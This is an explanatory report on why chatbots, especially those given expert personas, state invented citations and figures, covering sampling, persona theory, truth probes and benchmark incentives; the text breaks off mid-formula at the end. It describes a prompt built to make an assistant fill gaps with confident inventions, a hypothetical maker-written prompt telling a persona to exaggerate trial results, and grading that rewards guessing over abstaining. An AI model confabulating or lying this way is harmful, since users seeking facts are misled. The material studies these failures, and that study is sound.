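# Confident expert personas and confabulated specifics in language model output

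## The network, the character it plays and the details it gives

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a vast body of text to predict how a given piece of text continues. Chat programs such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these networks. Their answers often contain specifics, which are precise details that a reader could check, such as a citation, name, date or statistic. Many of these are right, but others are confabulations, false details that the network produces where it has no stored fact to supply. Confabulations are written as fluently as the rest of the answer, and they are especially hard to spot when the program speaks as an expert, because people expect experts to give exact figures.

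### How the text comes about

The network works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes it as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the text so far and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. Given "The capital of France is", the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, with most of the total on "Paris". A program then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A three-hundred-word answer takes several hundred rounds.

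Drawing tokens this way is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. In effect, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a sentence so far ends in "reduced admissions by", and the network gives 23% a probability of 0.4, 18% a probability of 0.3, 31% a probability of 0.2 and 27% a probability of 0.1. (Real figures may take several tokens, but the principle is the same.) At a temperature of 1, the program prints 23% four times in ten. At 0.5, the four probabilities become roughly 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the most likely token, a method called greedy decoding, so it prints 23% every time. This makes the answer consistent but gives it no better basis. At any temperature, the reader sees only the figure the program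 printed, not the alternatives.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across books, articles, code and web forums. Predicting well requires a lot of knowledge. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that a network cannot continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 without some grasp of multiplication. The resulting base model already makes a crude assistant if someone formats the text as a dialogue and lets the network fill in one side. In post-training, developers use many such dialogues to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that training sets, so that the assistant's lines become more helpful and accurate.

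Most chat programs also place a system prompt before the user's first message. In this text, which is usually hidden from the user, the developer describes how the program should behave and often assigns it a persona, the character whose words the network will produce. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used system prompts in experiments on historical characters to give each character's identity, era, way of speaking and limits of knowledge.

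A prompt can also remove the limits on what a character knows. To define an assistant that fills gaps with confident inventions, *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) uses a system prompt describing an "omniscient research librarian" who knows the answer to every query with certainty, however niche or private. The prompt for its honest counterpart describes a librarian "who models careful sourcing". The paper pairs both prompts with the same message, from a user about to make an offer on a 1972 split-level house in Cleveland.

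### An invented cardiologist

The following case and the trial in it are invented. A company sets up a chatbot with the system prompt "You are a senior cardiologist with thirty years of experience." A user asks which trial established the usual starting dose of a heart drug. The reply includes the trial's full title, three authors, a publication year and the claim that patients on that dose had "a 23% reduction" in hospital admissions. It contains no "I think" and no advice to look up the paper.

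The whole reply may be correct, the trial may be real but the figure wrong, or the title may be plausible but invented. Asking whether "it" knows the answer combines a question about the character with one about the network. The cardiologist knows the answer in the sense that a doctor in a novel does, because the role requires it. The network has encoded knowledge of the trial if its weights hold the fact in a form that suitable questions could draw out or that researchers could read from its internal activity.

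### The assistant as one character among many

The distinction between the speaker and the network is recent. Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a network predicting text can infer the beliefs and goals of the text's likely author, and that these inferences then shape what it writes next. In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus described the network as a simulator and the characters it produces as simulacra. Shanahan and colleagues adopted these terms and described everything a chat program says as role-play, with no authentic voice of the network underneath.

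Marks and colleagues, writing for the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, gave the idea its current name, the persona selection model. In their account, pretraining teaches the network to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional people, and AI systems from films and real life. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Anthropic's summary for lay readers, *The persona selection model*, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose psychology people can sensibly discuss even though he doesn't exist.

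The selecting works through evidence. Take a training example in which the input is x and the approved reply is y. The account asks what sort of character would say y in response to x, and predicts that training on the example will make the Assistant more like that character. In the notation of probability theory,

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) × P(character),

so characters who would have been likely to give the reply gain weight and the others lose it. Marks and colleagues think the strictest version of this, in which post-training does nothing except reweight characters, goes somewhat beyond the evidence.

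The looser version has decent support. It explains some otherwise odd behaviour, such as assistants occasionally describing themselves as human. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that the default persona corresponds to a particular direction in the network's internal activity, and that deliberate prompting or certain kinds of conversation can move the network away from it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model only on third-person stories about human characters gave the Assistant some of those characters' traits. The second result seems more telling, because the stories contained none of the Assistant's own lines and no direct evidence about what the Assistant is like.

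Anthropic says it does not know how complete the account is, and one of its own tests shows the difficulty. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide whether the user asked for help with a harmless dice problem or with poisoning a city's water supply. The network was continuing the user's words, not speaking as the Assistant, yet it wrote "heads", which led to the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, the same network before post-training typically gave about even odds. The Assistant's preferences had to some extent affected text outside the Assistant's lines, which would not happen in a neutral simulator of text. Anthropic also leaves open whether post-training gives the network goals of its own, and whether the account will still hold as post-training grows longer and more intensive.

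The argument about the cardiologist depends only on the claim that a character's assertions can differ from the knowledge encoded in the network. Researchers have tested this weaker claim more directly than the full theory.

### What an assertion reveals about the network

Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the gap between the network and its character with a game of twenty questions. They imagine a user who asks a chat program to think of an object and then tries to guess it. The character behaves like someone with an object in mind, answers consistently and at the end names, say, a teapot. If the user regenerates that last reply, the program will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well. The network never selected an object, and the character's claim to have one in mind was part of playing the game. They acknowledge that a program that writes hidden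 notes to itself could select one.

The cardiologist's trial could be like the teapot. A senior specialist who keeps saying "I don't recall" is a poor fit for the system prompt, so the likely continuation is a definite answer whether or not the weights hold one. How much such an answer should count for depends on a ratio:

odds that the fact is encoded, after the answer = odds before × P(definite answer | encoded) ÷ P(definite answer | not encoded).

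Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a cautious persona gives a definite answer 95% of the time when the network encodes the fact and 30% of the time when it does not, a ratio of about 3.2. A reader who started at even odds should, after a definite answer, put the chance that the fact is encoded at 76%. If an expert persona gives a definite answer 99% and 90% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.1 and the reader should end at 52%, having learned almost nothing about whether the network encodes the fact.

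The reverse inference, that a model lacks a fact because it stated something false, is just as unreliable. Andreas prompted a version of GPT-3 with a scene in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted both would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the same model wrote that Pat predicted the ball would land first, then immediately explained why Pat was wrong.

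Usually no such correction follows. Marks and colleagues consider a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The line alone does not show whether the author believed this, knew it was false and wanted the character to be wrong, or conceivably had some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message.

Researchers can look inside a network. Sturgeon and colleagues had models play ten historical figures, including Darwin in 1882, and five typical people of past eras. They then used a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones by the network's internal activity. With only a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B always answered questions about its identity in character, yet the probe found little change in what the network represented as true. Even after fine-tuning on in-character answers, the era's false beliefs moved by only 0.05 on a scale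 from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones. When the researchers wrote such a belief as the character's own statement and then objected that many experts disagreed, the model stood by it 14% of the time.

Deeper character training gave different results, with a shift of 0.12 and a defence rate of 62%. So the separation is clearer when a prompt sets the persona, as with the cardiologist, than when training builds it in, as with the Assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that the probe may register how plausible or coherent a statement is rather than whether the network treats it as true.

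Networks can also get facts wrong that they have encoded, even when nobody has asked them to play a character. In an example from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a model may name the Boardwalk club when asked where Oasis played its first gig, but fail when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it when given the passage that led up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not reliably recall 25–33% of them without reasoning step by step before answering. Wikipedia is a favoured source of training text, so the encoded share is probably lower for the results of a specialist drug trial.

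Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found a starker version of this in three small open models. For 9% of the questions, a classifier reading the network's internal activity ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced that answer in 1,000 samples. If the cardiologist's 23% is wrong, the correct figure may still be in the weights.

A character's "I don't know" is also an unreliable guide to what information the network contains. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to simulate Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob would be honest in saying he doesn't know the results, even though the network's weights still contain them.

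A model playing a character can also use information the character shouldn't have. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, wrote 480 scenes containing a fact hidden from one character, each with a twin in which only that fact differed, to detect lucky guesses. In 11 open-weight models, characters used the content of speech they could not hear at a rate 72 percentage points above guessing. Five of six proprietary models rarely did this. The hidden facts were in the prompt rather than the weights, but the lesson applies to both. Giving a network a persona does not reliably stop it from using information the persona lacks.

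Two questions about the cardiologist remain. The first is whether the expert persona reduces fabrication or increases it. It might reduce it by drawing out knowledge that a plainer prompt leaves unused. Andreas recounts an early test on popular misconceptions in which a prompt crediting the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%. But the persona might equally make the character answer when the network lacks the relevant information. The second question is how a reader who has only the reply and cannot look up the trial might tell whether the 23% is something the network learned or a fabrication.

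## What counts as confabulation

If the cardiologist's 23% is wrong, it could have gone wrong in several ways, and only one of them is confabulation. Suppose the trial is real and found a reduction of 18%. The 23% is a confabulation if it meets three conditions:

1. The chatbot gave the figure as fact to a user who wanted facts.
2. The figure is false.
3. Nothing the network learned about this trial supplies a figure, true or false, so 23% is there only because a percentage of about that size suits the sentence.

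The same reply can have other causes. It may be a stored error, where the network learned 23% from a widely copied web page that misreported the trial and gives that figure every time. It may be failed recall, where the weights hold the 18% but the wording of the question or an unlucky draw of tokens produced 23% instead. Or it may be a lie, where the drug's maker wrote the system prompt and told the cardiologist to exaggerate. The character then gives a false figure to mislead, and the true one may well be in the weights.

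The user cannot tell these cases apart, but they need different remedies. Rewording the question may fix a failed recall, but it cannot retrieve a figure that the weights do not hold. A stored error will probably remain after rewording too, and the user needs an outside source to correct it.

### A word from neurology

Neurologists used the term "confabulation" before it was applied to language models. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* (Caetano, Pinho and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Korsakoff, who described confabulation in patients with amnesia. In 1901 Bonhoeffer distinguished spontaneous, dreamlike confabulations from a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a gap in memory. Clinicians now call the second kind "provoked" because a question brings it on. A chatbot's invented citation looks more like provoked confabulation.

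*Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, who has damage to the frontal part of his brain. He correctly reports that he is married and has four children. When someone asks how long he has been married, he says four months, though it has been thirty years. When asked how he can have four children after four months, he says he adopted them, which is false. Henry can't reliably remember the answers, so he gives ones that are plausible given the rest of what he knows, without intending to deceive anyone.

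Listeners often cannot tell that an account is confabulated. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who told a radiologist that he had only come to the hospital with a friend, whose neurologist had noticed MG's problems and sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

The comparison with chatbots is imperfect in one respect. Henry both has the gap in his memory and believes what he says. With a chatbot, the gap is in the network, but the sincerity, if the word applies at all, belongs to the character.

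Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, recommend replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" because a hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, and a language model has none. They say "confabulation" implies neither perception nor consciousness, but admit that it is less well known and less vivid. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject both terms as mental metaphors that do not help people understand the mistakes. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* finds that patients and models behave alike, since both fill gaps and keep their stories coherent, but finds no such likeness in the underlying mechanisms.

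That limited likeness seems enough to justify the word "confabulation", especially as "hallucination" has become vague. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) uses "hallucination" for every kind of error, including bias and failures of common sense, and cites a survey that found 31 different frameworks for it.

### The case for "bullshit"

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater also objected to "hallucination", and in 2024 they proposed "bullshit" instead. They took the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a bullshitter pays no attention to the truth, unlike a liar, who is concerned with it, if only to oppose it. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a blog post on their article of the same name, quotes Frankfurt's remark that bullshit "need not be false". Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*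 summarizes their argument that ChatGPT is a bullshit machine because a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true and ChatGPT cannot care about anything.

Hicks and his coauthors distinguish hard bullshit, in which the speaker intends to mislead people about what he is up to, from soft bullshit, which needs no such intention. A program without a mind could then produce soft bullshit simply by lacking any attitude to the truth. In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) objects that the wind lacks one too, yet it isn't bullshitting when it makes a "shhh" sound in the trees, because it isn't saying anything.

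Fisher therefore redefines bullshit without referring to mental states. For her, a model bullshits when it answers a fact-seeking prompt with a statement that it has not first assessed for truth. A model can therefore avoid bullshitting if something assesses its statements first. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave her a detailed story about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond in front of photographers. In November, it answered the same prompt by stating that there was no documented incident of this kind.

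Fisher's version is easier to defend, but in both versions "bullshit" describes how an answer was produced, so it covers true answers as well as false ones. If ChatGPT is a bullshit machine, then its correct answer that Paris is the capital of France is also bullshit. The word may be a fair warning about chatbots in general, but it doesn't help a reader tell whether a particular figure, such as 23%, has any basis.

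### Defined by cause or by symptom

The three conditions at the start define confabulation by its cause, whereas *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines it by a symptom. In that paper, confabulations are claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary", and an answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number used to start a program's random draws.

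Farquhar and colleagues, for instance, asked the model LLaMA 2 Chat what the protein STARD10 does. STARD10 is a lipid transfer protein, but the model answered once that it inhibits a signalling pathway called mTOR, and at other times that it regulates the cell's internal skeleton, the recombination of genes or the breakdown of fats. The researchers distinguish confabulation from errors that come from bad training text, from lies in pursuit of a reward and from systematic failures of reasoning, so the two definitions agree about many cases.

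The trouble starts when someone uses the symptom to detect the thing. Write W for a wrong answer and V for an answer that varies when someone repeats the question. By symptom, a confabulation is W and V together, so

P(V | confabulation) = 1

for every network and every subject. Anyone who samples often enough will catch all the confabulations, and no experiment could come out otherwise. By cause, a confabulation is a wrong answer with nothing encoded behind it, and the same probability is something that researchers have to measure. It could turn out to be 0.9 or 0.4. The Oxford group's own blog post, OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), makes the near-circle plain by calling a changed answer under a new seed a "key test" of confabulation.

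The experiments are not circular, because Farquhar and colleagues tested whether their method, which measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning, picked out wrong answers of any kind. They inferred from its success that confabulations are a principal category of error. That inference is fair if confabulation means unstable error. But answers can be unstable for reasons other than the model having encoded nothing relevant, so the inference needs another step if confabulation means error of that kind.

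Their opening example may be such a case. The cancer drug sotorasib targets KRAS G12C, a mutant form of a protein, but when asked for its target, a model sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D. This inconsistency could have two causes. If the network encodes the right answer but doesn't produce it every time, the wrong answers are failed recall. If it has learned only "KRAS G12" and is guessing the last letter, they are confabulations.

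Confabulations can also be stable. Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so a program that uses it would pass the seed test on every question. Someone could abolish confabulation, by that test, with one setting and no change to the weights. (Farquhar and colleagues could reply that the seed is only one irrelevant detail among many, and that rewording the question might still upset the answer.)

Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, also defines confabulation in people by its cause. On his account, a person remembers something only if she would not bring it to mind now had she not taken it in earlier. He imagines Jane, whose depression makes her look back on every friendly meeting as unfriendly. Jennifer really was unfriendly to her, but Jane isn't remembering this, because she would look back on their meeting the same way however Jennifer had behaved.

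We can apply the same test to the 23% by asking whether the network would now answer 31% if the trial had found 31% and the training text had said so. A network that credited every heart trial to the same famous cardiologist would fail this test, as Jane does. Its answers would be consistent and sometimes correct, but it wouldn't have learned who ran any of the trials.

Other writers mix the two definitions or classify errors differently. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes a model that answers without sufficient knowledge, "leading to" arbitrary or inconsistent responses, so its definition includes an empirical claim about what insufficient knowledge causes. Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another's Lies?* attributes confabulation to the randomness of generation and treats a model's lack of data as a separate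 problem, with made-up authors and titles as the example. Under the definition by cause, those made-up authors are clearly confabulations.

Inconsistency has the advantage that anyone with a chat window can observe it, whereas its cause has to be inferred. The rest of this report still defines confabulation by its cause and treats inconsistency as evidence of it, because if confabulation simply meant inconsistency, nobody could ask how good that evidence is.

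### What it means for a network to encode a fact

A definition by cause needs an account of what it is for a network to encode something. The weights contain no line reading "18%" that a researcher could look up. Gekhman and colleagues propose a measure based on ranking. They collect right and wrong answers to a question, score each answer by some signal from the model, and compute

K = (pairs in which the right answer outscores the wrong one) ÷ (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer).

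K is 1 when every right answer beats every wrong one. The signal can come from the model's output, such as the probability of generating the answer, or from a probe reading its internal activity, and the two can disagree. One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is harder than it looks, because the Volvo B58 is a bus but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model Gemma 2 9B produced these scores:

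| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. The model gives the right answer a higher probability in three of them, so K is 0.375. The probe scores the right answer higher in all eight. Whether the network "encodes" the maker of the bus therefore depends partly on the test, and each of the usual tests misses different things.

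The simplest way to test whether a model knows a fact is to ask it many times and count the right answers. This gives too much credit to guesses. If a model asked for a trial's result answers "23%" with probability 0.4 only because that figure suits the style of the text, it will be right about four times in ten if the trial happened to find 23%. Gekhman and colleagues reduced the problem by asking about facts that are hard to guess, namely spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. A right answer appeared among the 1,000 samples for 44% of their roughly 1,700 questions, but the greedy answer was right for only 21%. They suggest that some of the occasional right answers were guesses.

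Repeated sampling also misses knowledge that a model never expresses. In 9% of cases, Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked first a right answer that the models never produced. The figure falls only to 7.2% on a stricter count, which also required that the model give the right answer a probability below 1% and that no reworded version of it appear in the samples.

Probes can find some of this hidden knowledge. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on four models, using ten sets of questions and tasks, and found that probes work best at the words that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random false answer as more suspect than a random true one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On trivia questions put to Mistral 7B Instruct, a probe reached 0.85 at the answer itself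 and 0.71 at the last token of the reply. The best score from output probabilities was 0.75.

They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to select one. This helped little on questions the model already got mostly right. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some cases where the model was mostly wrong, alternated between two answers, or gave more than ten different ones. The right answer was among the samples and could be identified from the model's internal activity, but the model did not generate it more often than the other answers.

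A probe may detect only that the network is uncertain. Gekhman and colleagues point out that evidence against one answer doesn't show that the network encodes the right one. For example, it could mark "BMW" as doubtful without encoding "Volvo Buses". Ranking all the candidate answers to a single question is a better test, and their probe still beat every output-based score on it in all twelve combinations of model and subject. Its average lead was 40%, but this varied widely between models (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21% to 24%. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

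Probes also generalise poorly to new tasks. When Orgad and colleagues tried a probe on a task it had not been trained on, it rarely did better than output probabilities, except between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. A low score may therefore mean only that the probe does not suit the task. Probes have particular difficulty with stable errors. Orgad and colleagues' probes identified questions on which a model would vary its answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but reached only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it would keep repeating one wrong answer. Perhaps stored errors and stored truths produce similar internal states in the model.

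These results complicate the charge of bullshit. Something in the networks tracks whether their output is true, at least for simple facts. But it often doesn't determine which words they produce, which is close to what Hicks and his coauthors object to.

In steering, researchers push a network's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes and check whether the answers improve. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, found that the internal activity of LLaMA models differs between genuine and fabricated answers, and they see great potential in using this difference to reduce fabrication. Gekhman and colleagues also mention studies that steered models to correct answers where the models had previously failed.

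An advantage of steering over probing is that the model states the fact itself. A general push towards truthfulness contains no information about heart trials, so if it reliably changes the model's answer from 23% to 18%, the 18% was presumably in the weights. A drop in false answers is weaker evidence, since the push may only have made the character more willing to say "I don't know". If steering changes nothing, the fact could still be in the weights, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong direction or pushed too gently.

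A good result on any of these tests is some evidence that the network encodes a fact, but bad results on all of them only make it likely that the network doesn't. The exception is a trial that never took place, which has no true result to encode. In that case, the only remaining question is whether the network picked up the falsehood from somewhere.

### Hard cases

Suppose that the trial did find 23% and that the network produced the figure by chance. Bernecker discusses a patient who has lost access to his own biography but happens to give the right number when asked his age. Bernecker counts this as confabulation because the answer has the wrong causal history, even though it is correct. The definition by cause could also include such cases, but it keeps the requirement of falsity because a count of fabrications is a count of false details. The lucky 23% therefore falls outside the definition.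 It is still no sign of knowledge, so it gives a user no reason to trust the next figure.

A citation may give a real paper's correct title and year but add two coauthors who did not work on it. Because a citation contains several specifics, there is no good answer to whether the citation as a whole is a confabulation. In this example, the title and year probably draw on encoded knowledge, and the coauthors are confabulations unless the network learned them from a faulty bibliography. Farquhar and colleagues also assessed the parts of longer texts separately, splitting GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and labelling each one true or false. Anyone who counts fabricated citations has to decide whether one invented coauthor is enough to count the whole citation as fabricated.

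A model trained on thousands of repetitions of the myth that people use only ten per cent of their brains may repeat it in every sample. This is a stored error, not confabulation under either definition. Farquhar described this limitation in a University of Oxford press release (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

The falsehood can be new or obscure. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye disease called bixonimania and wrote fake research about it. Some chatbots then relied on this false source and reported the disease as real. A model that repeats a well-known myth may also have the correction in its weights, because many people have written debunkings. If another question or persona brings out the correction, the model had both stored the error and failed to recall the correction.

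Some personas are supposed to invent things. Suppose a user asks a chatbot playing a novelist for a scene in which a cardiologist cites a trial, and the chatbot makes one up. The trial does not exist and the model's weights contain no information about it, but the user did not want facts. Fisher holds that the output of such a request cannot be true or false, so it cannot be a confabulation.

Whether an invented answer is a confabulation depends on whether the user wants facts, and not only on the persona. If the user stops the story to ask the novelist which real trial she based the scene on, and she makes up another one, that answer is a confabulation. Invented answers from the "omniscient research librarian" and the cardiologist are confabulations too, because their users wanted facts. The cardiologist is as fictional as the novelist, but his user asked which trial established the dose.

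## Why models supply precise details they do not have

Suppose the network behind the cardiologist persona never learned which trial set the usual dose. It still learned what an answer looks like, because its training text contains millions of citations that follow a few patterns, such as a surname, "et al.", a journal, a year and a result. This trial's details appeared in that text once or never, so the network can reproduce the pattern without having the details.

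### Filling in a citation

The probabilities in this example are invented. The reply so far reads "The usual dose comes from a trial by", and a surname has to follow. The network spreads probability over names common among heart researchers, with 4% on Andersen, 3% on Patel and less on each of several thousand others. The program draws "Andersen". The next tokens, "et al. in the", are nearly certain because citations often continue that way. Few journals publish large heart trials, so the *New England Journal of Medicine* gets 35% and the *Lancet* 25%. The network can estimate the year from when the drug was new, but no single year gets more than 8%. A result comes next, and 23% is a typical reduction in hospital admissions.

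Each choice is reasonable given the words before it. But even if all these probabilities were accurate, the chance of getting the surname, journal and year all right would be at most 0.04 × 0.35 × 0.08, or about one in 900. If the network had encoded the trial, the right surname might have had a 95% probability, but the printed reply would look the same.

People who start writing a citation nearly always finish it, so once a model has written "Andersen et al.", Andersen's trial is presented as real in all the likely continuations. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a continuation such as "actually never mind, I have no idea" is unlikely when the training text contains no such retractions.

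Kalai and Vempala attribute models' inventions to the goal of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of the training text. They argue that writing one token at a time is not the cause, at least statistically, because any probability distribution over whole documents can be rewritten as a distribution over next tokens. A program that drew entire citations at once from the same distribution would therefore invent just as many.

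### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala argued that a language model would invent facts even if its training text contained no errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". Their main example is birthdays. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

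The argument depends on the singleton rate,

sr = (number of questions that the training text answers exactly once) ÷ N,

where N is the number of training examples. Suppose the training text consists of ten statements about birthdays. Six give Einstein's, two give an actress's, and two obituaries each give the birthday of someone mentioned nowhere else. The singleton rate is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. (Half of the four people are singletons, but the rate is a share of statements, not of people.)

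This rate estimates how much the network has missed, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If we remove one of the ten statements at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining nine never mention its subject. By the same reasoning, the next statement from the same source has roughly a 20% chance of being about someone new. The source gives a date for that person, so a network that imitates the source will give one too, and that date will almost always be wrong.

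The 2025 version of the theorem makes this exact. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here err is the share of all responses that are wrong, with "I don't know" counted as a valid response. The smallest number of wrong answers that any question has is m, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures miscalibration. With 100 million training examples, 20 million singletons and a δ of 0.01, the bound is

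0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − 0.01 ≈ 0.17,

so at least 17% of responses will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at most about 20.1% of the time on these numbers, which leaves little room for a higher floor. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone would be 0.90 and the bound would rule nothing out.

Miscalibration, δ, is measured on the answers to which the network gives a probability above 1/m. It is the difference between how often the network produces one of these answers and how often one appears in the training text. If the network produces them too rarely, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would make it better at predicting the training text. Pretraining rewards better prediction, so it pushes δ towards zero.

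The theorem also assumes that:

- the training text contains no false statements;
- each question has one correct answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions;
- there is only one way to write each answer;
- users ask the same mix of questions as the training text contains.

Kalai and colleagues expect the error rate to be higher where the first, third or fourth assumption fails. The second assumption matters more in the cardiologist example, because drug trial results are not random. A network that has learned about similar drugs could predict this drug's effect better than chance, though it would still rarely get the exact percentage right.

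The original 2023 paper contains several bounds that rest on different assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one of them has an error term that grows with the amount of training text, until the bound no longer rules anything out. Removing that term requires also assuming that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to appear.

A finished chatbot does not have to invent details. A model can avoid the bound by being badly calibrated, for instance by replying "I don't know" far more often than its training text does, and developers can teach it to do this in post-training.

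### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues derive the singleton bound from a more general result, which links generating true statements to recognising them. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from the training text and half are plausible falsehoods, all equally likely. Anyone can use the network as a judge in this test by accepting a statement if the network gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then

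err ≥ 2 × (share of test items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The factor of 2 arises because the network generates any falsehood the judge wrongly accepts at least twice as often as it appears in the test. The falsehoods share half of the test equally, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it, but the judge accepts only statements to which the network gives a probability above 1/|E|. The other two terms allow for valid statements that the judge wrongly rejects.

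For birthdays that never appear in the training text, the judge can only guess whether a stated date is correct. It misjudges about half the items, so the lower bound on the model's error rate is close to 100%. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that a network can learn, so models rarely misspell words.

Other errors occur because the network represents a learnable pattern badly. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The network receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, gave the correct count, one.

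The singleton bound, which concerns facts that appear only once in the training data, fits citations poorly, as Kalai and Vempala acknowledged from the start. Academics advertise their work, so even an uncited paper tends to be listed on a CV, an institutional web page and several indexes. They therefore saw "no statistical reason" why pretraining should lead to invented references. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that the cause may instead be poor representation, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database built from the same text.

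That is plausible, but it explains less than the account of birthdays does, because it gives no way to predict how many references a model will invent. In the cardiologist example, the title and main result of a major trial probably appear many times in the training text. The singleton argument applies better to a figure reported in a single table for one group of patients.

### Grading that rewards a guess

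Post-training could in principle remove most of these inventions by teaching the assistant to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue in both papers that the usual way of grading models works against this. Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing never scores lower than abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing false claims.

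In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column shows how many points per 100 questions each model would have scored if it had lost a point for every wrong answer.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

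On accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

They propose that benchmarks deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error and state this in the question. The expected score of an answer is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

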